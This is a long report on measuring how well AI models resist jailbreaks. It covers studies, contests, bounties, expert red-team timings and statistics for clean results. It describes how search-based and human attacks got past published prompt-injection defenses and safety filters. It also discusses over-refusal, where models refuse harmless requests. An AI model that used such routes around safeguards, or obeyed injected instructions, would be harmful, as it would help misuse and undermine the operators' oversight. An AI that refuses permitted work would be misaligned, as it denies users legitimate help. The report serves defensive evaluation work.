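The three sizes of Llama 2 and the smallest Llama 3 did not fit the curve. They were much harder to attack than expected from their exam scores, even for far more capable attackers. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that the models' safety training is the reason. Llama 2 was known for refusing harmless requests, and the smallest Llama 3 appears to have had adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks. Later Llama models followed the same trend as other developers' models.

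Leaving these models out makes the link between capability and resistance look stronger than it is across all 29 targets. The omitted models are also the study's best evidence that intensive safety training can protect a weak model. Panfilov and colleagues would have liked to measure each target's defenses by the computing power spent on its safety training, but developers rarely disclose that, so the researchers used the exam score instead. Newer models tend to have both higher scores and more safety training, so the trend cannot separate the effect of capability from that of safety training.

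### A forecast for human testers

Panfilov and colleagues also used the curve to predict how well people will do against future models. They represented a human tester by an exam score of 89.8% and took the median curve across targets, with *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. Putting different target scores into their equation gives these predictions:

| Target's exam score | Predicted share of goals a human achieves |
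|---|---|
| 70% | 82% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% (equal to the human) | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2% |

The last two rows show that the forecast is sensitive to small score differences near the top of the exam. A score three percentage points higher cuts the predicted success rate to about a fifth, and a few badly written questions could change a model's score by that much.

The forecast is also based on the assumptions that human ability stays fixed and that the four automated methods are a fair substitute for human testers. Panfilov and colleagues point out that human testers learn as they go, reusing a trick that worked for one goal on the next. Training can also make a model a much better attacker than its exam score suggests, as OpenAI later showed with GPT-Red.

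Human testers can still break AI models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, keeps a public record of safety tests called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In a November 2026 contest included in the tracker, human testers broke all 24 ranked models, succeeding in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant one.

### A much weaker link among competition entrants

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, found by contrast only a weak link between capability and resistance to attack. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about the institute's work, compared models' resistance in a public attack competition with their scores on GPQA, an exam of graduate-level science questions. More capable models did slightly better, but the talk's published summary gives an R² of only 0.097, which means that GPQA scores explain about 10% of the variation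 in resistance. Davies attributes most of the recent improvement to companies' spending on safeguards.

The competition was apparently the one that Gray Swan (2025) ran with the institute that spring. People made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models, acting as agents, to carry out 44 harmful behaviors, and about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded.

The two studies disagree less than an R² of 0.83 and one of 0.097 suggest. One reason is the choice of models. Panfilov and colleagues included very weak ones, while the entrants in a competition for AI agents were probably closer together in ability. Statisticians have a formula for what this does to a linear relationship. If the spread of abilities shrinks to a fraction *u* of what it was and everything else stays the same, the new R² is

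R²*u*² / (1 − R² + R²*u*²)

Narrowing the spread to one-third of its original width would lower R² from 0.83 to about 0.35. Lowering it to 0.097 would take a spread about one-seventh of the original width. That is possible but extreme, so the narrower range probably explains only part of the difference.

The attackers also differed. The attackers in Panfilov and colleagues' study had fixed abilities and started afresh on each goal, and the leading target models outscored all of them. In the competition, many people had a month to learn what worked, and scoring somewhat higher on science exams may not make a model much better at resisting them.

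Spending on safeguards probably accounts for much of the rest. The institute's experts needed about five hours to get past one model's safeguards on biological weapons but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. General capability cannot explain this, since the model was the same. Davies attributes the difference to the extra protection companies give to a few of the most dangerous subjects.

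*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, found a similarly wide range among four leading models. The researchers ran the same automated attacks on each model and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost of finding one above $14,000. FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment by their developers. It did not measure that investment, but a difference of more than two hundredfold among models of the same generation would be hard to explain by capability.

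A newer model from the same company can also be easier to attack. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a single-message persuasion attack succeeded in 0.42% of attempts against Fable 5 and 7.63% against its successor, Fable 5.1. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judges ruled the response harmful.

More capable models seem to be harder for an attacker of fixed ability to attack successfully, while differences among leading models depend mainly on how much their developers have invested in safeguards. If a developer runs the same automated attacker against each new model, the attack success rate may fall because the models have become more capable and the attacker has not, even if each new model is no safer from a skilled person than the one before.

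### Larger and smaller models from the same developer

Comparing different sizes within one model family removes some of the differences between companies. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) tested twelve models, first with plain harmful requests and then with the same requests wrapped in attack prompts. In the Qwen2.5 family, the success rate of the wrapped requests fell from 70.8% at 0.5 billion parameters to 51.2% at 7 billion and 12.6% at 72 billion. In the Llama family, it fell from 65.6% at 1 billion to 17.4% at 70 billion.

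Wrapping the requests multiplied the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by between 5.7 and 18.1, depending on the model. The factor for the smallest Qwen model was about 18, which implies that it complied with roughly 12% of plain requests. For the largest Qwen model, any factor in the range implies that it complied with between about 1% and 2.5%. The two models therefore differ by around 10 percentage points on plain requests and 58 on wrapped ones, so a plain test can make small and large models look more alike than they are under attack.

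The low harm rates for plain requests are also the least certain. The researchers calculate that if their judge wrongly flagged more than about 1.8% of harmless responses, the best models' rates for these requests would be entirely false alarms. They therefore consider it only weakly supported that wrapping affects small models slightly more.

The pattern is less regular in other studies. In *JailBound* (2026), the mid-sized models were the easiest to attack in three families: the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the 9-billion Qwen3.5 and the 12-billion Gemma. One possible reason is that very small models cannot write a harmful answer good enough to count. Panfilov and colleagues mention earlier research in which weak models were not useful enough to produce harmful output, while highly capable ones refused more consistently. A mid-sized model could then be capable enough to give harmful help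 but not yet reliable at refusing. Whether this pattern appears would depend on a study's judge, since one that checks only for compliance would count a small model's useless instructions as a success.

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models from several developers and found a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success. With only seven models, the correlation would have to reach about 0.79 in either direction to be statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. A model's developer seemed to matter at least as much as its size. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model failed 62.0% of the time, compared with 30.8% for a Llama model less than half as large.

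Models in the same family differ in more than size. Panfilov and colleagues assume that a developer gives all sizes of a model similar safety training, which is plausible but hard to check from outside. On the whole, the evidence suggests that larger models are more resistant, at least when the smallest and largest are far apart in size, but it does not justify assuming that a model is more resistant than one half its size.

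### What training methods change

A controlled comparison of training methods would start with one base model, train copies in different ways and attack all the copies identically. Outsiders can rarely do this with a leading assistant, because developers release one finished version that combines several methods. Panfilov and colleagues considered giving all their targets the same safety training but decided it would cost too much and would not represent the models people use. Each available comparison isolates one part of the training process, and many use older or smaller models.

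The clearest early test of RLHF was Anthropic's 2022 study, where RLHF assistants got better scores from the preference model than prompted assistants built on the same base models. That result is now mainly of historical interest, because some form of preference training has become standard and developers are more concerned with what to add to it.

**Constitutional AI**, which Anthropic introduced in late 2022, uses written principles in place of human judgments of harmlessness but keeps human judgments of helpfulness. A model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to the principles, and developers train it on the rewritten versions. A model then uses the principles to choose the more harmless of two responses, and developers use those choices to train the preference model. Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistants more harmless than ones trained with ordinary RLHF at a similar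 level of helpfulness. Like the RLHF result, this one is old and came from crowdworkers much less skilled than today's specialist attackers. Anthropic has since used written rules to train constitutional classifiers, which are filters that operate alongside the model. Davies's team has attacked these with the company's cooperation and helped it fix the weaknesses they found.

**Reasoning about a policy before answering** gives a model time to work out the purpose of a request. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, developers teach a model the text of their safety policy and train it to consider the relevant parts before it responds. Panfilov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zaremba and others, in which attacks succeeded less often when a model spent more computing power on reasoning. This type of experiment can show the benefit of reasoning by changing only how long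 the same model reasons. Showing the benefit of learning the policy would require a second model trained to reason without it.

Results from AI agents also suggest that a model's first step matters, though they are harder to interpret. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, tested 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) in December 2026. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, agents that began by using a tool carried out the dangerous request 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that began by writing something. However, Arena did not assign the agents to act or write first. An agent that is about to refuse will usually start with a written reply, so the difference does not show that making agents write first would prevent the harm.

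**Adversarial training** adds successful attacks to the training data, along with the responses the developer wants. In a 2026 Microsoft experiment, researchers trained an attacker and a defender against each other. This is a good controlled example because they ran the same tests on the same model before and after this training. The attack success rate fell much less on attacks that people had shared online than on HarmBench, probably because the defender had trained against a narrow range of attacks.

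Keeping up with attackers through adversarial training may also take a lot of computing power. Panfilov and colleagues cite Howe and others (2025), who concluded that attackers gain more from additional computing power than defenders gain from additional adversarial training.

Small comparisons of training methods can also mislead because the same method does not produce the same weaknesses each time. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured how vulnerable small models were to 3,212 adversarial prompts, with 20 responses to each. Models that shared only a training recipe differed in which prompts worked on them at all three sizes tested, from 150 million to 1 billion parameters. If a researcher trains one model by each of two methods, tries a few attacks on both, and finds that one resists an attack that defeats the other, the cause may be the method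 or chance differences between training runs. Training several models by each method and using many attacks would help to separate the two.

### Why over-refusal has to be measured too

Any developer can lower a model's harm rate by making it refuse more requests. This is obvious when the model refuses everything, but harder to spot when it refuses only somewhat more often. If a developer reports that attacks succeed half as often as before, the model may have become better at recognizing harmful requests, or it may be refusing more requests of all kinds. The harm rate would be the same either way, and only testing the model on harmless requests can show which happened.

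*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* reports a test of self-reminder prompting, which adds an instruction reminding the model to behave responsibly. The attack success rate fell from 50% to 10% on one model and from 45% to 5% on another, the largest reduction of any defense tested. The test used only 20 prompts per model, so each prompt accounted for five percentage points. The study also did not measure how often the reminder made the models refuse harmless requests, so the lower rates may partly reflect excessive refusal. The same may be true of Llama 2's unusual resistance to attacks, since that model was known to refuse too much.

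How much over-refusal matters depends on who is asking. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) describe how the data company Scale AI tests whether models will help with hacking. They point out that most people who ask an AI model about computer security are developers, students and defenders. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 such requests are malicious. A model that refuses 99% of the malicious requests and 20% of the others will turn away about 10 attackers and 198 legitimate users. A model that refuses 95% and 2% will also turn away about 10 attackers, but only 20 legitimate users. A table of harm rates would still rank the first model as safer, because it complies with 1% of malicious requests and the second complies with 5%.

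Oathout and colleagues count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. They write four versions of a request on the same topic and check whether the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. This test is harder to pass than one whose harmful requests are all on one topic and harmless requests all on another, because a model could pass that one by reacting to the topic alone.

Several public tests use a similar idea. XSTest pairs harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, with unsafe ones that resemble them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page covers 81 models and marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates models well. OR-Bench contrasts harmless requests on sensitive subjects with toxic ones. The version described in Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* identifies refusals by matching phrases, so it can make the errors already described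 for that kind of judge, now in both directions. If a model answers a harmless question but includes an apology, the program may wrongly record an over-refusal.

In December 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis began publishing its Safety Index, a ranking that averages the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered, with more weight on refusals. According to the firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index draws on five tests, including a version of OR-Bench and a new test of whether refusals hold up under common attack techniques. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out subjects such as bias, on which people disagree about the right response.

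A score that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones prevents a model from ranking first by refusing everything, but it also hides which kind of error a model makes. For example, if the score were an average that gave refusals two-thirds of the weight, a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones would score 90%. A model that refuses 85% of harmful requests and answers every harmless one would also score 90%, although it fails to refuse three times as many harmful requests. Someone choosing a model for a chemistry class and someone worried about chemical weapons would want to see the two rates separately.

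Over-refusal can also change after a model's release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a test with 542 biology prompts, written by specialists and divided into three levels of risk. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, now runs the test regularly on models from ten developers. Most results were steady between early October and early November 2026, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. Figures from the model's launch would by then have misrepresented how it treated ordinary biology questions.

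### Current figures

The table shows recent results for harmful requests. The tests differ in their attacks, judges and subjects, so figures in different rows cannot be compared.

| Test (2026) | Attempts | Judge | Share of attempts or prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking: Oathout and colleagues, six models | 1,849 prompts, each a single message | Language model | 44% for the worst, an open-weight model; under 16% for every leading closed model; under 1% for the best two |
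| Chemical weapons: Gray Swan, 54 models | One attempt | Not named in the tracker's overview | GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4%, GPT-6.2 Sol 2.3%, Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% |
| Biological weapons: Gray Swan, 54 models | One attempt | Not named in the tracker's overview | GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9%, GPT-6.2 Sol 3.3%, Gemini 4 Neon 6.2% |
| Agents' dangerous tasks: Arena, reported by 凤凰网科技, 15 open-weight models | 735 requests, five runs each | Language model | 15% of runs on average, from 3.6% to 44.2% |

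These rates are low for the best models, but nearly all of them are for a single attempt. If each attempt succeeded independently at Gray Swan's 2.9% rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, someone who made 25 attempts, the limit in Panfilov and colleagues' study, would have a 52% chance of succeeding at least once.

Arena's results show why it can be misleading to assume that every run of every request carries the same risk. The most compliant model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, carried out dangerous requests in 44.2% of runs. Under that assumption, it would have complied at least once in five runs with about 95% of the requests. The actual figure was 68.3%, so it must have complied with some requests regularly and with others rarely or never. Across all 15 models, the compliance rate rose from 15% for a single run to 28.8% for at least one of five runs. Arena took its requests from real conversations with AI models,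 which makes them more realistic than most test prompts. However, it chose 735 dangerous ones from 180,000 conversations, so the 15% measures how often agents comply with such requests, not how often users make them.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models itself, without safety filters, because a motivated attacker could do the same. The results fairly show what each type of model offers an attacker, but not whether the closed models had better safety training. Part of the closed models' advantage may come from filters, which the developer of an open-weight model can supply but cannot force anyone to use.

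## Tests by adaptive attackers: competitions, bounties and expert teams

Competitions, bounties (cash rewards for finding failures) and expert teams test assistants against adaptive attackers and reveal far more failures than fixed prompt sets do.

### What changes when the attacker can adjust

A fixed prompt set measures the share of its prompts that work, but an adaptive attacker needs only one and can use each refusal as a clue to what to change. If one wording in a hundred gets past a safeguard, a random sample of wordings will give an attack success rate (ASR) of about 1%, but a persistent attacker will probably find a wording that works and can then reuse it.

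Fixed sets also go out of date. People chose their prompts because they worked on earlier models, and developers may since have trained newer models to resist them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) contrast testing on fixed sets with computer security, where evaluators assume that the attacker knows how the defense works and has plenty of computing power. They argue that testers cannot prove a defense is robust, only fail to break it after trying as hard as possible.

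### Twelve published defenses, tested again

Nasr and colleagues, most of them at AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 defenses. Some protect against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to answer forbidden requests. Most of the defenses' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

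Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add instructions to the prompt. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters. Data Sentinel and MELON run a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on a standard test, but Nasr and colleagues raised this to 96%. Their attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and in every case they tried against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the new attacks got past it every time. They made the model perform a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

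One of the automated attacks was a search program. A language model wrote candidate attacks, software scored how close each one came to the goal, and the model revised the best ones, using up to 800 queries per scenario. The table compares this search with a fixed attack. Both were tested in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an AI agent handles tasks such as email and the attacker hides instructions in the material the agent reads.

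| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
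| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so that test could not show whether any of the defenses helped. The search shows that some probably did. PIGuard, for example, lowered the attack success rate on both models, but the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed also fell, from 74% to 39%.

These rates are higher than most real attackers would achieve. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defense could be beaten, not how hard that would be. They gave the attacks ample computing power, and against filters they let the search program see the filter's confidence score. They also warn against using the results to rank the defenses, because they did not test all 12 in the same way.

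### People and software on the same scenarios

The researchers also held an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked models with and without some of the defenses. People and the search program both attempted 29 of the scenarios. For each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

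Nasr and colleagues give several reasons why this comparison is difficult:

- Up to about 500 people attempted each scenario independently, while the search had one run. Its results vary a lot between runs, so it would probably have done much better with several.
- Contestants range from experts to beginners, and some submit the same thing over and over. The average contestant is therefore a poor measure of what people can do.
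- A program can make hundreds of attempts in the time a person takes to write a few. Counting attempts favors people, and counting hours may favor the program.
- People chose how much effort to put into each scenario, while the program treated them all alike.

Success rates averaged over contestants can be misleading, as the contest's own results show. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded with no defense and 43.7% with Spotlighting. With PromptGuard, in a different scenario, the rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. More likely than not, these rates rose because different people attacked the two versions, or because contestants had more practice by the time they reached the defended one. The defenses are unlikely to have made the model so much easier to attack.

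### A public contest with 1.8 million attempts

The 2025 contest run by Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was much larger. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the organizers' paper, reports that almost 2,000 people took part between March 8 and April 6. They did not know which of the 22 models they were attacking. The 44 target behaviors included leaking private data and taking forbidden actions with simulated tools. An automated judge gave quick verdicts, and contestants could appeal to human experts.

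Gray Swan calculated the attack success rate for each model by dividing successful chats by all chats. The lowest rate was 1.47%, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on (1,613 of 110,089 chats). The lowest for another company's model was 2.41%, for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The highest was 6.49%, for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

The 1.47% success rate doesn't show that the best model was nearly secure, because contestants got every model to carry out all 44 behaviors. At that rate, an attacker would succeed about once in 68 chats on average, and a determined person could hold that many in a day or two.

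The top five contestants on the leaderboard tied at 924 "unique breaks." If a unique break means one behavior on one model, as seems likely, the maximum was 968 (22 × 44), and it may have been lower because two models joined late. The tie suggests that these five had found nearly every break the contest allowed. For them, the attack success rates of a few percent mostly reflected how many attempts each break took.

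The organizers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. With one attack per behavior, the success rate was 20% to 60% of behaviors, depending on the model, and with ten it approached 100% for most models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also found that attacks that worked on the more resistant models tended to work on the others. Many people can therefore reuse an attack that one skilled person discovered, even on models that person never tried.

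A fixed prompt set made this way is a hard test when it is new, but it becomes easier once developers can train on the attacks. The organizers therefore planned to keep the set private and update it through future contests.

### Bounties on a guarded assistant

Contests usually cover many models and many kinds of failure, but a bounty can direct the same effort at one safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty that Anthropic ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Filters checked each prompt and response for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. It gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined here as a single method that got detailed answers to all ten.

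The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. None of the reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine reports answered more than six questions in that much detail. Anthropic paid $95,000 for partial successes and survey responses.

The filters would also have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so the result showed that strong protection was possible but not that Anthropic could provide it in a usable product. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this. They later built filters that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but they tested these with automated attacks rather than another bounty of this kind.

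In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and invited anyone to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people made more than 300,000 chat interactions over about 3,700 combined hours. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants succeeded on the sixth and seventh days, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

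*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports bounties on four versions of the filters. The paper counts an attack as a high-risk failure if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Filters | Attempts | High-risk failures | Failures per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
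| Separate filters for prompts and responses | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version, which also monitors the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version of the filters. They found one high-risk failure, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal jailbreak. This version refused very little ordinary traffic, unlike the filters in the first bounty.

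The failure rates are less precise than they look. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk failures on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic had also changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions before testing the last two versions. The improvement is plausible, but the bounty results alone do not establish it.

Nobody in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the third version either. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the program did, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty therefore showed only that its participants had not found a universal jailbreak in the time they spent.

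### Expert time as a measure

AISI's own red team often reports how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Davies calls this a rough metric, but it is closer than an ASR to measuring the effort an attacker needs, since an ASR depends on how many weak attempts the testers include.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in late 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. The team took 10 minutes to break the earlier model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than 7 hours to break the later model's. For the earlier model, the team found and applied an attack that was already public, but the later model required a new one. The attacks worked about equally well.

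The time needed to break a model also varies by subject, as with the model that took five hours on biological weapons and ten minutes on other harms. Davies gives a similar range across companies, with some of the latest models taking about 30 minutes and others about five hours. An announcement that safeguards now take hours to break may therefore apply to only one company's model on one subject.

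In a more recent test on hacking, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had identified for the test, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. Penligent, a security company, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of pre-release testing of GPT-5.6, some of them within hours. These times can't be compared with the earlier increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours, which was for biology.

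OpenAI reports that its newer GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence of progress against the attacks tested, but outsiders cannot tell from it how many hours an expert would need to find a new attack.

The time experts take to break a system is also an imperfect measure, partly because it usually comes from one team breaking one system once. If the chance of finding a jailbreak were the same in every hour, a single success after 7 hours would be consistent with a long-run average anywhere between about 2 and 276 hours (the 95% interval). The measure also leaves out the years the team spent learning the work. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack, but a novice who obtains a finished attack may need only minutes to use it.

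In February 2026, AISI announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When software does most of the searching, a measure of how hard a system is to break needs to include the cost of computing as well as the expert's hours. One way to do this is to estimate the price of a universal jailbreak in dollars, as FAR.AI's leaderboard does.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

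A test by FAR.AI shows that safety training can give little protection even against easy attacks. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) sent DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every plain request. The researchers then tried three kinds of attack that needed no advanced expertise.

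| Attacker's time | Success rate across subjects |
|---|---|
| About 15 minutes | 100% |
| About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

Success rates were between 98% and 100% in every subject. Someone had already published the 15-minute attack for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked without changes. This model would have scored perfectly on a fixed set of plain requests.

A success rate near 100% does not by itself distinguish DeepSeek's model from a well-defended one, because AISI also gets high rates of compliance from the strongest systems once it has found a universal jailbreak. The difference is in the effort required, which was about 15 minutes for DeepSeek's model and more than 7 hours for AISI's jailbreak. This comparison is rough, because the teams, questions and standards of success were different.

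The attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro also left its abilities in biology, chemistry and coding almost intact, but some attacks do reduce a model's abilities. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions under two attacks designed to get past older filters. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. An attacker who defeats a strong safeguard may therefore get worse answers than the model would normally give, and a judge that checks only for compliance would not detect this.

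Struppek and colleagues point out that developers cannot repair an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A company that runs its model on its own servers can add a filter, retrain the model or ban an account, but anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can keep using the version that fails.

### Does a higher cost prevent misuse?

AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and Davies says the institute's attacks have become more sophisticated whenever defenses have improved. Given this record, a company has little basis for claiming that no one can defeat its safeguards, and testers who find no jailbreak probably stopped too soon.

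The same record also supports a more hopeful reading, because most people who might misuse an assistant are not professional red-teamers and will not spend days on an attack. AISI argues that strong defenses on the most capable systems can delay when dangerous help becomes easy for many people to get. Governments and companies could use that time to prepare.

Sharma and colleagues offer a simple model of why partial protection might be enough. Suppose a harmful project has ten steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each, the rate their most successful participant achieved. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%. The researchers present this as an illustration, and the real protection is probably weaker, because an attacker can ask again or look up a missing step elsewhere, and a universal jailbreak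 would provide answers to most of the steps at once.

The researchers recorded how much effort successful attacks took, but not how many would-be criminals gave up, so these tests did not measure deterrence. A safeguard that takes seven hours to break presumably stops more people than one that takes ten minutes, but the effect is probably much smaller if someone publishes the finished attack. Developers can limit the harm from a published attack by finding and fixing weaknesses quickly, but only while they control the model.

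Deterrence also depends on how much effort it takes to misuse the easiest model with the necessary abilities. A person who needs seven hours to get past one company's safeguards may switch to another model that takes fifteen minutes, if it is good enough for the purpose. Strong safeguards therefore do the most good when they protect a capability that no weakly defended model yet has. That benefit may not last long, since AISI's report, citing outside data, put open models between four and eight months behind closed ones in late 2025.

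### Prizes, skill, access and time limits

Contestants work toward whatever earns the prize. In Anthropic's first bounty, an answer received full credit once it had half the detail of an unguarded model's, so participants had little reason to seek more. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful reports had mainly exploited weaknesses in the scoring rather than the filters. Anthropic later raised the top reward to $35,000, paid extra for more detailed answers and reduced the payments for attacks that worked on only a few questions. Nasr and colleagues' contest rewarded short attacks, so it was a weaker test of long ones. An unclaimed $15,000 prize is also weak evidence about attackers to whom success would be worth millions.

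Recruiting hundreds of beginners can lower a contest's average success rate without making the model any safer from its best attacker. Organizers can avoid this distortion by reporting the strongest participants' results separately, along with how many people attempted each task. They also have to decide whose attempts to count. Cunningham and colleagues excluded users whose requests the filters rarely blocked, because some might have been using the free access for other purposes. Including them would have made the failure rates look lower.

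Attackers also do better with more information. The search program's success rate against MELON on a Llama model was 76% without information about how the defense worked and 95% with it. In Anthropic's public demo, participants could see from an automated grader whether their answers were good enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying to follow the instructions. OpenAI gave AISI much greater access, including unreleased versions of safeguards and the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse, and switched off some protections so that AISI could test others separately. An ordinary user might not find a jailbreak in the same number of hours as testers with that much help, but if those testers failed to find one, it would be stronger evidence of safety than the same failure by an outsider.

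The timing and length of a test can make a model look more or less safe than it is. OpenAI's o3 joined the Gray Swan contest late, when contestants had already learned what worked on other models, and the organizers think this may have raised the success rate of attacks on it. More often, a short test makes a model look too safe. If Anthropic had closed its demo after five days, it would have reported that nobody had got the model to answer all eight questions. The one high-risk failure in its production filters took 30 hours to find, so a program that gave each tester three working days would probably have missed it.

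## What a clean test result proves

A test result is clean when the test finds no harmful responses. This never rules out failure: in Anthropic's public demo, attackers first succeeded on the sixth day. But a clean result puts an upper limit on the plausible failure rate, and for simple tests this limit is easy to calculate.

The calculation assumes that testers draw prompts at random from a stated set of uses, that the outcome of one prompt doesn't affect the outcome of another, and that the judge's verdicts are correct.

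### The highest harm rate that fits a clean result

If a model's harm rate is *p*, the probability that *n* independent responses are all harmless is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A model with a 1% harm rate has a 90% chance of getting through 10 prompts without a harmful response, a 37% chance of getting through 100 and a 0.5% chance of getting through 520.

Now suppose that testers have sent 520 prompts and seen no harmful response. A harm rate of 1% is hard to believe, because a model that bad had only a 0.5% chance of passing. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. They solve (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 for *p* and call the answer the 95% upper bound:

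*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, about 2.996, rounded up. Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularized this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983, because doctors face the same problem when nobody in a small drug trial has a side effect. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) lists clinical trials, diagnostic tests and monitoring of drugs already on sale as areas where people often base safety claims on the absence of observed harm.

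Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to safety tests for language models. AdvBench has 520 prompts, so a clean result puts an upper bound of 0.57% on the rate of harmful responses, or one in 174. The largest of the eight tests that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, so a clean result lowers the bound to 0.14%, or one in 701.

Testers who always calculate the bound this way will set it below the true harm rate in at most 5% of tests. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this model's rate is below 0.57%, because that chance also depends on what people had reason to believe about the model beforehand. The bound also isn't an estimate of the rate, which may be far lower.

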